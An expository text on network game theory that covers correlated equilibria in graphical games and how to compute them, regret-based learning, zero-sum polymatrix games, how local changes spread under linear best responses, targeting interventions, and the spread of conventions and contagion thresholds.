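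The shared-good game on the path A, B, C has two pure equilibria, one in which B provides and one in which A and C do. Suppose one of them is selected by a fair coin flip, and each player is advised to play their part in it. Each player can tell from their own advice which equilibrium was selected, so everyone does best to obey.

Each player gets 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 in the mixed equilibria. No distribution over profiles could give the worst-off player more, because A's and B's payoffs never add up to more than 1.5.

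The coin can be public here, since each outcome is itself an equilibrium. Other correlated equilibria require each player's instruction to be kept secret from the others. *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) gives the example of two drivers approaching a crossing. Both get 4 if they both stop, and 0 if they both go. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A mediator picks one of the three profiles in which at least one driver stops, each with probability 1/3.

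A driver told to go knows that the other will stop, so going gives a payoff of 5 and stopping gives 4. For a driver told to stop, the other is equally likely to stop or go, so both actions have an expected payoff of 2.5. The drivers' total payoff averages about 6.7, compared with 6 in each pure equilibrium and 5 in the mixed one, so no lottery over Nash equilibria gives as high a total. If the drivers could see each other's advice, though, two drivers told to stop would each prefer to go.

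A coarse correlated equilibrium can include an action that is always worse for the player than another available action. Suppose A has a third action in the shared-good game, which provides the same good at a cost of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If A uses it whenever the coin selects A and C, A averages 0.7. Committing in advance to any single action would earn A at most 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because A, on being told to use the third action, would switch to providing the good at a cost of 0.5.

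### Correlation that follows the network

A correlated equilibrium can be far more complicated than the game. Suppose 50 separate pairs of neighbours play the shared-good game. Each pair has two pure equilibria, so there are 2^50 ways to combine them, and every distribution over these combinations is a correlated equilibrium. Writing one down could take about 10^15 numbers. But each player's payoff depends only on their own pair, so choosing each pair's equilibrium with an independent coin of suitable odds would give everyone the same expected payoff as the full distribution.

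Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003), in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, proved that a similar simplification works for every graphical game. Any correlated equilibrium P has a replacement Q, also a correlated equilibrium, that gives every player the same expected payoff and whose dependence follows the game's network. They construct Q as follows:

1. For each player, take the probabilities that P gives to the combinations of actions in its neighbourhood, counting the player itself.
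2. These local probabilities determine the player's expected payoff, both from obeying and from disobeying. Any distribution with the same local probabilities is therefore a correlated equilibrium with the same payoffs.
3. Of all these distributions, let Q be the one with the highest entropy, Σ Q(s) log(1/Q(s)), which measures how random a distribution is.

Using Lagrange multipliers, Kakade and colleagues showed that Q is a product with one factor per neighbourhood:

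Q(s) = ψ_1(s^1) · ψ_2(s^2) · … · ψ_n(s^n) / Z.

Here s^i is the part of s in player i's neighbourhood, each ψ_i is a table of non-negative numbers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A distribution of this form is a Markov network, which is similar to a Bayesian network but with undirected edges. Each ψ_i has as many entries as player i's payoff table, so describing Q takes about as much space as describing the game.

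Local sources of randomness are enough to produce Q. On a long path, for example, once we know what two adjacent players do, the actions on one side of them tell us nothing more about the actions on the other side. One could draw the actions from one end to the other, looking only at the last two each time. (Looking at one isn't enough, because a player's payoff may depend on how the actions of its two neighbours are correlated.)

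The actions of distant players may still be strongly correlated. Suppose a coin decides whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered players on a path provide the good. The first player's action then determines the last player's, however long the path is. Here Q equals P, and each player's action follows from its neighbour's.

On trees, one can compute correlated equilibria from local probabilities alone. The unknowns are numbers P_i(s^i), one for each entry in each player's payoff table, and they must satisfy three sets of linear constraints:

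- Obeying is best for every player.
- Each player's local probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.
- Where neighbourhoods overlap, they give the same probabilities to the actions of the players they share.

On a tree, any solution gives a correlated equilibrium. The probability of a profile is the product of P_i(s^i) over all players, divided for each edge by the probability of the two neighbours' actions. A linear program can maximise the total payoff, or any other linear objective, subject to these constraints. For the path A, B, C, the program has 16 unknowns, and the highest total is 2.5, reached when B alone provides. If payoffs must also be equal, the best solution is the fair coin, which gives each player 0.75.

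In networks with cycles, the local probabilities may not come from any single joint distribution. Suppose five players on a cycle have local probability tables in which one pair of neighbours always acts differently and every other pair always acts alike. Each table is possible by itself, and the tables agree wherever they overlap, but no combination of five actions is consistent with all of them.

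Papadimitriou and Roughgarden add constraints that rule out such cases. There are too many constraints to list, but the algorithm only needs to find one that a proposed solution violates. It can do this by working through the network bag by bag, so it finds the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial time on networks of bounded treewidth.

### Why one equilibrium is easy to find and the best is hard

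Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard on general networks. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved this with a game based on a 3SAT problem in which no variable appears in more than five clauses. Each variable has a player who chooses true or false and always gets 0. Each clause has a player who picks one of its three variables and gets 1 if that variable's value satisfies the clause. The total payoff can equal the number of clauses only if some choice of values satisfies them all. Finding an arbitrary equilibrium of this game is easy, since the variable players can choose anything and the clause players can respond.

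An algorithm can find a correlated equilibrium of any graphical game in time polynomial in the size of the payoff tables, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when the tables are small. The obstacle to finding a correlated equilibrium is the number of unknowns. With 100 players and two actions each, there are only 200 inequalities but 2^100 unknown probabilities.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden start from a proof that a correlated equilibrium exists, which doesn't use Nash's theorem. If there were no correlated equilibrium, linear programming duality implies that the inequalities could be given non-negative weights that make the weighted sum of the players' gains from disobeying positive at every profile.

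To see why this is impossible, consider a player with two actions, 0 and 1. Let y be the weight on switching from 0 to 1, and z the weight on switching from 1 to 0. Suppose all players randomise independently and this one plays 1 with probability y/(y + z). If switching from 0 to 1 would gain it g on average, switching from 1 to 0 would lose it g. Its weighted gain is therefore

[z/(y + z)] · y · g − [y/(y + z)] · z · g = 0.

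If every player randomises in this way, the weighted sum is zero on average, so it can't be positive at every profile. If y and z are both zero, any probability works. With more actions, the right probabilities are the steady state of a Markov chain, where the flow into each action equals the flow out.

The algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, a standard technique for linear programming, to search for weights that the proof shows cannot exist. Each time the method proposes weights, the algorithm computes the independent randomisation that shows they fail. The expected payoffs this requires are easy to calculate because the payoff tables are small. The search fails after polynomially many proposals, and a suitable mixture of the computed randomisations is a correlated equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call this "ellipsoid against hope".

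Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar pointed out in 2010 that limited numerical precision can stop this algorithm from finding an exact equilibrium, and gave a three-player game on which it fails. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed the problem in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) by answering each proposal with a single action profile. Since the weighted sum is zero on average, it must be zero or negative for at least one profile. Their algorithm finds such a profile by fixing one player's action at a time without letting the average rise above zero.

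The corrected algorithm produces an exact equilibrium with rational probabilities. Few action profiles have positive probability, at most 201 for 100 players with two actions each. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but that can still be very long. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of steps grows with N^6, where N is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of actions. In this example N^6 is about 4 × 10^15, although they note that a tighter estimate is possible.

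### Repeated play instead of a mediator

Players who face the same game repeatedly can use its history as the shared signal for a correlated equilibrium. This is the usual reply to the objection that most networks have no trusted mediator.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proposed a rule called regret-matching in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. A player who has just played a calculates its regret for not playing another action a′, which is how much more it would have earned by playing a′ in every past round in which it played a. If the regret is positive, the player switches to a′ with a probability proportional to it. When everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the action profiles converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

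If P(s) is the fraction of rounds in which the players chose s, a player's average regret for not replacing a with a′ is the negative of the left-hand side of the earlier inequality. P is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret.

Regret-matching requires a player to know only its own payoff function and the history of play. In a graphical game, its payoff table and its neighbours' past actions are enough. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give a version for players who know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received, and don't know how many other players there are.

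Simpler rules lead to coarse correlated equilibria. In smooth fictitious play, a player is more likely to choose an action the higher its average payoff would have been if the player had always chosen it. Roughgarden (2018) shows in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that the average of play is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to (log m)/ε², where m is the number of actions. This number doesn't depend on how many players there are. Best-responding to the last round has no such guarantee. If everyone in the shared-good game alternates between providing and holding back, each player averages 0.25 but would have averaged 0.5 by always providing.

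Repeated play answers the objection well when the same neighbours meet many times under stable conditions. Drivers who meet once at a crossing have no history to use, so they still need a traffic light. The players also don't control which equilibrium they approach, and in the shared-good game the total payoff could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 even if they settle on a Nash equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden knew of no way to find the best correlated equilibrium through such learning rules. But *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) gives two algorithms that converge to the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy and can be interpreted as distributed learning.

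Allowing more equilibria also makes predictions less precise. Roughgarden accepts this but points out that it need not matter for estimates of how much selfish behaviour reduces the total payoff. Many proofs that every Nash equilibrium achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible total also apply to every coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Zero-sum networks

Learning to play a correlated equilibrium usually doesn't give the players a Nash equilibrium. If A, B and C alternate between their two pure equilibria, each provides the good half the time. But if they randomised independently with those frequencies, B would do better to stop providing.

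However, the players' separate frequencies do form a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum polymatrix games, where all the players' payoffs add up to zero at every profile. Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, give an example with inspectors and evaders. Each exit belongs to one inspector, who can watch only one exit at a time. Each evader picks an exit and gains 1 if nobody is watching it; otherwise the exit's inspector gains 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, and subtracting this constant from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.

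Cai and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium with a linear program. Its variables are a mixed strategy for every player and a number w_i for each player i, where w_i must be at least i's expected payoff from each of its actions. The program minimises the sum of the w_i. The constraints are linear because a polymatrix payoff is a sum over neighbours, so the neighbours' probabilities are never multiplied together.

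Each w_i is at least i's best-response payoff, which is at least i's actual payoff. The actual payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of the w_i can't be negative. It can be zero only if everyone is best-responding, meaning the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Since an equilibrium exists, the minimum is zero, and solving the program gives an equilibrium.

The same argument applies to coarse correlated equilibria. Let w_i be player i's expected payoff in one of them. By definition, i couldn't get more by committing to a single action. Because payoffs add up over edges, the payoff from that action depends only on how often each neighbour plays each of its own actions, not on any correlation between neighbours. The w_i add up to zero, so together with the players' separate frequencies they solve the linear program. The average strategies of players who minimise regret therefore approach Nash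 equilibrium, as Cai and Daskalakis (2011) had already proved. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) extends this class of games to situations that change over time.

Players' average strategies can approach an equilibrium while their current strategies keep changing. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) studies when the current strategies also converge, and its analysis covers constant-sum polymatrix games.

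In a zero-sum network, unlike a two-player zero-sum game, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. Cai and colleagues give an example with three players on a path. A can only play heads, while B and C can play heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if they match and loses 1 to B if they differ. B wins 1 from C if they match and loses 1 to C if they differ. When C plays heads, B gets 0 whatever it plays. If B plays tails, A loses 1 and C gains 1. If B tosses a fair coin, everyone gets 0 on average. Both of B's strategies form equilibria with C playing heads, so B can shift payoff from A to C without changing its own.

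Players also can't always combine strategies from different equilibria. Suppose three players in a cycle each want to match the next player and differ from the previous one. Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing tails. But if one player plays tails while the other two play heads, the player before it in the cycle loses both of its games and would rather switch. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) shows that large classes of zero-sum polymatrix games have more than one equilibrium, so players in them may still have to coordinate on one.

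## How far a local change travels through the network

In the shared-good game, the actions of players at opposite ends of a long path can depend completely on one another, while in other games a change at one end hardly affects the other. How far an effect reaches is easiest to calculate when players choose amounts, such as hours of study or spending on research, because they can then change their behaviour slightly.

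Suppose player i chooses a number x_i and gets the payoff

a_i·x_i − x_i²/2 + β·x_i·(sum of its neighbours' actions).

As a function of x_i this is a parabola with a single peak, so the best response is

x_i = a_i + β × (sum of its neighbours' actions).

The baseline a_i is the amount the player would choose if its neighbours chose zero, and β measures how strongly it responds to each neighbour. If β is positive, actions are complements, as when students study more because their friends do. If β is negative, they are substitutes, as when firms do less research because they can use their neighbours' research.

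### Adding up walks

Let G be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if i and j are neighbours, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium all the best responses hold at once, so x = a + βGx. Solving for x gives

x = (I − βG)^(−1) a,

where I is the identity matrix. On the path A, B, C with every baseline at 1 and β = 0.25, each end chooses 1 + 0.25·x_B, and B chooses 1 plus a quarter of the ends' total. Substituting gives x_B = 1.5 + 0.125·x_B, so B chooses about 1.71 and the ends about 1.43.

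If β is small enough, the inverse matrix equals the infinite sum I + βG + β²G² + …. The entry of G^k for players i and j is the number of walks of length k between them, where a walk moves from neighbour to neighbour and may revisit players. One walk of length zero starts at B, two of length one, two of length two and four of length three, so B's action is 1 + 2(0.25) + 2(0.25)² + 4(0.25)³ + …, which again comes to 1.71. The sum also describes how actions adjust over time. If all players start at their baseline and respond to their neighbours in each round, their actions after k rounds equal the sum over walks of length up to k.

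Sociologists already used this sum, now known as Katz–Bonacich centrality, to measure a person's importance in a network. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, proved that equilibrium actions are proportional to it when all players have the same baseline. In their model, each player's action can also discourage everyone else's, as when firms share a market. This scales all actions down by the same factor, so each player's share of total action still equals its share of total centrality.

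### One change on a ring

Now take a long ring with β = 0.25 and raise one player's baseline by 1. Let d_k be the change in the action of a player k steps away. The other players' baselines stay the same, so for k ≥ 1

d_k = 0.25 × (d_(k−1) + d_(k+1)).

If each step multiplies the effect by r, then r = 0.25(1 + r²), and the solution below 1 is r = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. The first player's own change satisfies d_0 = 1 + 0.5·r·d_0, so d_0 is about 1.155. Reversing the sign of β makes the effect alternate in sign with each step, because a player who does more leads its neighbours to do less, which leads their other neighbours to do more.

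| Steps from the first player | Change if β = 0.25 | Change if β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.309 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.022 | −0.022 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | −0.0016 |
| Whole ring, total | 2 | 0.667 |

Each player's action affects two neighbours' best responses, so the total change D satisfies D = 1 + 2βD, which gives D = 1/(1 − 2β).

How far the effect travels depends heavily on β. At β = 0.45, each step multiplies the effect by 0.63, and the total effect is 10. At β = 0.49, the factor is 0.82 and the total is 50. As β approaches 0.5, the factor approaches 1 and the total grows without limit.

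Small effects on distant players can still add up if there are many of them. On an infinite tree where every player has three neighbours, with β = 0.25, the effect on each player is multiplied by about 0.293 with each step away from the change. But the number of players doubles with each step, so the combined effect at each distance is multiplied by about 0.586, and the total across all players is 4.

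### When there is one stable equilibrium

Whether effects die out depends on the eigenvalues of G. Each eigenvalue λ has a pattern of changes across the players in which the changes of a player's neighbours add up to λ times that player's own change. One round of responses therefore multiplies the pattern by βλ.

With complements, β must be below 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the network's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is 2 for a ring and √2 for the three-player path, so the limits on β are 0.5 and about 0.71. For the star with 99 outer players, it is √99, so the limit is about 0.1.

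Above the limit, actions escalate. On the three-player path, once the ends have responded to B, B's best response is 1 + 2β + 2β²·x_B. If 2β² is 1 or more, this is always larger than x_B, so there is no equilibrium. An upper bound on actions, such as 24 hours in a day, restores an equilibrium. With positive baselines and complements, this equilibrium is unique, according to a result by Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan that Bramoullé and Kranton cite.

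With substitutes, actions cannot escalate in this way, but there may be several equilibria. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) showed that if actions must be at least zero and δ·|λ_min| is below 1, there is a unique equilibrium and it is stable, meaning that players return to it after a small disturbance. Here δ = −β is the strength of substitution, and λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue, which is negative.

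The proof uses a potential function, which changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player changes its action:

φ(x) = Σ (a_i·x_i − x_i²/2) − δ·Σ x_i·x_j, with the second sum over all links.

Every player acts as if it were maximising φ. If φ is strictly concave, only one profile satisfies all the players' conditions for a maximum. Strict concavity requires the smallest eigenvalue of I + δG, which is 1 + δλ_min, to be positive.

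Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players with three neighbours each. In the first, the players are split into two groups of three, and each player's neighbours are the three players in the other group. The second is a prism, made of two triangles with matching corners linked. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 in the first network and −2 in the prism, so the equilibrium is unique for δ below 1/3 in the first and below 1/2 in the prism.

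At δ = 0.4 and with baselines of 1, both networks have an equilibrium in which everyone chooses about 0.45. Suppose three players on one side of the first network each do 0.01 more. The players on the other side each want to do 0.012 less, which makes those on the first side want to do 0.0144 more, and so on, moving the network towards an equilibrium in which one side chooses 1 and the other chooses 0. In the prism, some of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, so they share the adjustment and the disturbance fades.

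The condition is exact when everyone has the same number of neighbours, but can be too strict otherwise. A star with three outer players and equal baselines has a unique equilibrium for every δ below 1, but the condition guarantees this only up to 0.58. When δ·|λ_min| is above 1, every stable equilibrium has at least one player choosing zero. At δ = 1, the maximal independent sets from the shared-good game again give equilibria, with their members choosing 1 and everyone else choosing 0.

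### Players who block a change

A player at a limit may not respond to a small change, and so may not pass it on. Bramoullé and Kranton call this a "dam" effect. In their example, with β = 0.25 and baselines of 1, a single link joins two groups of four players, and all members of a group are neighbours. Without an upper limit, the two players who connect the groups choose 6.67 and the others choose 5.33. A change to any player's baseline then affects all eight.

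If nobody can choose more than 6, the connecting players choose 6 and the others choose 5. The connecting players would like to choose 6.25, so a small change in one group leaves them at 6, and the other group's actions stay exactly the same even though the network still connects the two groups.

### Responses that shrink differences

Effects fade even when best responses are nonlinear, as long as they form a contraction. This means that there is a fixed ρ below 1 such that, if no neighbour's action changes by more than some amount, each player's best response changes by at most ρ times that amount. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one equilibrium, which players approach by responding in rounds. On the ring with β = 0.25, ρ is 2β = 0.5 because each player responds to two neighbours.

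If the players are in equilibrium and one player's payoff changes, that player's best response shifts by some amount D. Counting the rounds of adjustment that follow shows that the effect on other players shrinks with their distance from the first.

1. In the first round only that player moves, by D.
2. In each later round, the largest movement is at most ρ times the largest in the round before.
3. A player k steps away cannot move before round k + 1, so its total movement is at most D(ρ^k + ρ^(k+1) + …) = Dρ^k/(1 − ρ).

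On the ring, this bound limits the change at three steps to at most 0.25, while the true change is 0.022. The bound is loose because it assumes every neighbour moves by the largest possible amount. Contraction is also a stricter condition than a unique equilibrium requires when actions are substitutes, as the prism shows. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) extended the lowest-eigenvalue approach to payoffs that need not follow a particular formula, using measures of how strongly payoffs curve and how strongly players interact.

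Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, applied contraction to games that unfold over time. A player's action is a plan for what to do at each moment given what has happened so far. Each player's payoff depends on its own plan, the average of its neighbours' plans, and a random process that may differ between players. One-shot games are a special case, and the network can be infinite as long as each player has finitely many neighbours.

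Neuman and Tuschmann require ρ = ℓ/γ to be below 1. Here γ is the rate at which a player's marginal payoff falls as the player does more, and ℓ is the most that the marginal payoff can change when the neighbours' average action changes by one unit. A player can offset that change by moving at most ρ. Because players respond to an average, having more neighbours doesn't make the condition harder to meet. If players responded to a sum, a player with 100 neighbours would need β below 0.01 for this kind of contraction.

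If the players' random processes are independent, the covariance between the behaviour of two groups is at most a constant times ρ^k, where k is half the distance between the groups, rounded up. The constant depends on the sizes of the groups, the maximum size of an action and the aspects of behaviour under study. The distance is halved because chance events between two groups can affect both and so correlate them. After k rounds of responses starting from zero, a player's plan depends only on random processes fewer than k steps away. Two groups nine steps apart are therefore independent after five rounds, and only later adjustments can correlate them. The bound requires independent random processes because a price change that affects everybody can correlate players at any distance.

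### Solving for one player from its surroundings

If distant players hardly matter, one can approximate a player's equilibrium action without solving the whole game. Neuman and Tuschmann keep only the players within k steps of that player and treat everyone else's action as zero. If no action is larger than M, the error in the central player's action is at most 2Mρ^k.

On the ring with β = 0.25 and baselines of 1, everyone chooses 2 in equilibrium. Keeping one player on each side gives exactly the three-player path solved earlier, so the first approximation is B's action of 1.71. With M = 2, the approximations improve as follows:

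| Steps included | Players included | Computed action | Actual error | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.714 | 0.286 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.923 | 0.077 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.979 | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.994 | 0.006 | 0.25 |

Doing this for every player and combining the answers gives an ε-Nash equilibrium of the whole game, with ε = 2Mρ^k(L_a + 2L_z), where L_a and L_z bound how fast payoffs can change with a player's own action and with its neighbours' average. If the equilibrium actions on a region's boundary are already known, the actions inside the region can also be recovered exactly. With the boundary held fixed, the players inside respond to each other and their actions converge to the equilibrium.

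The number of steps needed doesn't depend on population size, but the number of players within those steps depends on the network. With ρ = 0.5 and M = 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes nine steps. That covers 19 players on a long ring, 181 on a large square grid and 39,365 on a tree where everyone has four neighbours. In a social network where a few steps reach almost everyone, the method might save nothing.

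Cirant and Redaelli (2026), in *On the Unimportance of Distant Players in Sparse Stochastic Differential Network Games*, reached a similar result for games in which each player steers a randomly moving state, such as a position, and steering lowers the player's payoff. They replaced all players beyond a certain distance from a central player with arbitrary trajectories. The resulting error in the central player's trajectory shrinks exponentially with that distance, however long the game lasts. In a mean-field game, by contrast, each player has little influence on any other because the population is large.

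The proof assumes that each player's cost is strongly convex in its own state and depends only weakly on its neighbours' states. This dependence must be weak enough that a player's influence falls with distance faster than the number of players at that distance grows. If costs are less convex, the error bounds depend on the length of the game, and distant players may matter more in longer games.

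### When the effect does not fade

Contraction fails when a small change can make a player jump from one action to another. In the messaging-app example, if the player at one end of a path finds a new use for the app, everyone on the path ends up adopting it, however long the path is.

Bramoullé and Kranton point out that in games with two actions, a change often either has no effect on other players or sets off a cascade. One neighbour's switch doesn't change the choice of players who strongly prefer not to adopt, and if most players have already adopted, few are left to switch. A change travels furthest when many players are close to switching.

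### Choosing whom to target

Suppose a planner can raise one player's baseline, perhaps with a subsidy, and wants the largest increase in total action. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (2018) calls the effect on the total a player's "keyness" and expresses it as another form of Bonacich centrality. On the path A, B, C with β = 0.25, raising B's baseline by 1 adds 1.71 to the total, while raising A's adds 1.43. With β = −0.25, the figures are 0.57 for B and 0.86 for A, so an end player is now the better target, because B's extra effort discourages two neighbours and A's discourages only one.

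If influence runs in one direction, the most active player may not be the best target. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) distinguishes a player's action, which depends on the walks through which others influence it, from its keyness, which depends on the walks through which it influences others. A player whom everyone copies but who copies nobody may do very little and still be the best one to subsidise.

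When effects fade quickly with distance, a planner can estimate a player's keyness from a small part of the network. On the ring, about 97% of the total effect falls within two steps of the target when β = 0.25, but only about 40% does when β = 0.49.

Removing a player is a different intervention because it also cuts all the walks that pass through that player. Ballester and colleagues show that, with baselines of 1 and no market-wide effect, removing player i lowers the total by b_i²/m_ii, where b_i is the player's centrality and m_ii is the part of that centrality that comes from walks returning to the player. Dividing by m_ii avoids counting a walk again each time it revisits the player. On the three-player path, removing B lowers the total from 4.57 to 2, a drop of 1.71²/1.14, or about 2.57.

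The most central player isn't always the best one to remove. In an example with 11 players, player 1 connects two groups of five, and the members of each group are all neighbours of one another. Player 2 belongs to one group and is also a neighbour of player 1. At β = 0.1, player 2 is the most central player and the best to remove. At β = 0.2, player 2 is still the most central, but removing player 1 lowers the total by 41.67, compared with 40.33 for player 2.

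Choosing targets one at a time can also reduce the total less than choosing them together. At β = 0.2, the total is about 92. Removing player 1 and then the best remaining target leaves 35, but removing players 2 and 7, one from each group, leaves about 24.

A planner might instead change the links. *Network Interventions* (2026) compares this with paying players directly, and describes an earlier result that any intervention on links has the same outcome as some intervention on individuals. Linking A and C on the path with β = 0.25 raises everyone's action to 2. Raising A's and C's baselines by 0.5 each would do the same, because a link to a neighbour who chooses 2 also adds 0.5. The costs may differ, so the planner still has to compare them.

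With substitutes, new links can never raise the highest total contribution possible in equilibrium, but they can change who contributes. Bramoullé and colleagues consider two towns with four research firms each, linked in a ring within each town. Four new links then give every firm a third neighbour. For δ between 1/3 and about 0.45, only some firms do research in any stable equilibrium if all four new links run between the towns, but every firm does some if two of them stay within the towns.

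## How a convention spreads under local and under global interaction

When players choose between two conventions, such as two file formats, one player's switch can set off a cascade that reaches everybody. Whether this happens depends on how many others each player meets and whether those others also meet each other.

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys work on how conventions spread under local and global interaction, using a game with the payoffs below. Each player picks one action, here called "new" or "old", and uses it with everyone it meets.

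| | The other plays new | The other plays old |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays new | 3 | 2 |
| Player plays old | 0 | 4 |

If a share s of the players someone meets use the new action, that person's average payoff is 2 + s from the new action and 4(1 − s) from the old one. The new action is therefore at least as good once s reaches 0.4. Let q be this critical share.

The actions are complements, and everyone playing new and everyone playing old are both pure equilibria. All players would be better off with old, which gives them 4 each instead of 3. But new is safer, because against someone equally likely to play either action it gives an average payoff of 2.5, while old gives 2. Economists call such an action risk-dominant. In a two-action game, it is the action with q below 1/2.

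Suppose 1,000 players start with the old convention, except for a few who are committed to the new one. In every round, each of the other players chooses a best response to the previous round's choices.

On a ring where each player has two neighbours, two adjacent adopters are enough to spread the new action to everyone. The player on either side of them has one adopting neighbour out of two, a share of 0.5, so it adopts. The action then advances one step per round in each direction and reaches the other 998 players in 499 rounds.

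If everyone meets everyone, each player meets 999 others, and 40% of 999 is 399.6. No one else ever switches if there are 399 committed adopters, but if there are 400, the remaining 600 players all switch in the next round.

### Morris's contagion threshold

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked which networks let an action spread from a small group to everyone through best responses alone. The population is infinite, but each player has a limited number of neighbours. A player adopts the action if at least a fraction q of its neighbours have, and a network's contagion threshold is the largest q at which some finite group of adopters can convert everyone else. On a line the threshold is 1/2, because above that a player adopts only if both neighbours have, and the players just beyond the two ends of the group each have only one adopting neighbour.

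Cohesive groups, whose members interact mostly with each other, stop a new action from spreading. If every member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group, and all members start with the old action, none will ever switch. Morris proved that contagion fails only when such groups block it, which gives a method for computing the threshold.

On a square grid, each player has four neighbours. In the group of players on or to the right of a vertical line, those on the line have three neighbours in the group, and the rest have all four. If none of them has adopted the action at the start, none will adopt it when q is above 1/4. Such a line can be drawn beyond any finite group of initial adopters. When q is 1/4 or below, one adopting neighbour is enough, so the action spreads everywhere. The threshold is therefore exactly 1/4, and an action with q = 0.4 can't take over the grid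 by best responses.

If diagonal neighbours also count, each player has eight neighbours. A player on the vertical line has three neighbours outside the group, so the threshold is at most 3/8. It is also at least 3/8, which can be shown by having players adopt in order of their distance from a central point. For a player far from the centre, the line through the player perpendicular to the direction of the centre contains at most two neighbours and divides the others evenly. Those on the side nearer the centre have already adopted, so at least three of the eight have adopted before the player does.

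If neighbourhoods extend two steps in each direction, a player has 24 neighbours, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 10/24, or about 0.42. An action with q = 0.4 therefore fails to spread with eight neighbours but can spread with 24. As neighbourhoods on the grid grow further, the threshold approaches 1/2.

The contagion threshold can't exceed 1/2 on any network. Suppose q is above 1/2, and count the links between adopters and non-adopters. A player who switches has more links to adopters than to non-adopters. Its links to adopters leave the count and its links to non-adopters enter it, so the count falls by at least one. The count starts at a finite number and can't go below zero, so only finitely many players ever adopt.

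Thresholds are well below 1/2 in networks that branch quickly. In a hierarchy where everyone has one superior and two subordinates, the threshold is 1/3, because an action passing downwards reaches people who have only one adopting neighbour out of three. According to Morris, behaviour that spreads fast at first reaches players who interact little with each other, and then stalls. Adding some branching to a local network lowers the threshold less. If players on a line have ten neighbours on each side, and a hierarchy of this kind gives them up to three more, the threshold is at least 10/23, or about 0.43.

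Below the threshold, contagion still needs a suitable initial group, and above it both conventions can persist. On the four-neighbour grid with q = 0.4, a two-by-two block of adopters neither shrinks nor grows, since each member has two adopting neighbours and nobody outside the block has more than one. This result depends on the adopters being few and in one place. *Interactive contagion* proves that if each player starts with the risk-dominant action with positive probability, however small, a large enough population playing with its nearest neighbours ends up coordinating on it. Separate groups can help each other spread, because a player between two of them may have an adopting neighbour in each.

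### Occasional mistakes

If players always choose best responses, the convention they settle on depends on where they start. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) added a small probability ε that a player picks the wrong action in any round. These mistakes mean that no convention is permanent, but the population spends most of its time in the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave.

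Weidenholzer gives figures for 101 players who all meet each other, with q = 0.4. Moving everyone from old to new takes 40 simultaneous mistakes, and moving them back takes 60. When ε is small, 60 simultaneous mistakes are far rarer than 40, so in the long run nearly everyone plays new nearly all the time.

The switch may take a very long time, though. If ε is 0.01 and everyone starts with old, the chance of 40 or more mistakes in one round is about 10^−52. Even at a billion rounds a second, the switch would take far longer than the age of the universe.

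Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that a new convention can spread quickly when players interact with only a few neighbours. On a ring of 101 players with two neighbours each and an error rate of ε = 0.01, two adjacent players adopt the new action by mistake about once every 100 rounds. It can then spread to the others in about 50 rounds. If players slip back to the old action, those at the edges of the affected stretch soon return to the new one, so the change lasts. On a ring of 1,000, adjacent mistakes happen about once every ten rounds, so the process doesn't take longer to start in a larger population.

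| Who meets whom (q = 0.4) | Mistakes needed to leave "old", 101 players | The same, 1,001 players |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 40 | 400 |
| Ring, k neighbours on each side | at most k | at most k |
| Square grid, four neighbours | 2, then one at a time | 2, then one at a time |

When ε is small, the expected wait is roughly proportional to (1/ε)^k, where k is the number of mistakes that must happen together. Ellison therefore concluded that when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what a large population does, even though both kinds of matching eventually favour the same action.

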